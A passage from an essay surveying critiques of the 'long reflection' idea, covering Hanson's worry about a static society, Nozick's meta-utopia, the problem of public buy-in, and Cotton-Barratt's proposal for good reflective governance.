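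Hanson also fears that the reflection would produce a static society. People might grow so used to debate without change that they came to see it as ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Stocker doubts that the debate would go well, because philosophers learn from the events around them. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and the philosophers of the long reflection might likewise fail to see the faults of their own society.

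In Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", many communities would each try out their own idea of a good society, people could leave whenever they wished, and no community could impose its idea on the rest. People could learn from these real experiments, though someone would have to guarantee the right to leave. Governments could deal with the veto by making the reflection expire unless people renewed it, but a single failed renewal might give someone enough time to launch the ships.

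Public support may be the most immediate problem. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) accepts that most people don't think much about the very distant future. He sees this as partly an advantage, because people who are content once their main needs are met might accept limits on a few dangerous technologies in return for health and abundance. Aguirre claims that overwhelming majorities already want slower and more careful AI development. Even if they do, they may not want to postpone humanity's biggest decisions for 10,000 years. One participant in the discussion of Hanson's post thought it unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding, for thousands of years, anything that extends life beyond 120. Ord's version might allow such treatments, which would make it much easier to defend to voters.

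Arel also mentions Owen Cotton-Barratt's proposal for "good reflective governance", in which people think carefully before each major decision instead of pausing once for a very long time. This would be less demanding for any one generation, but each would have to choose it again.
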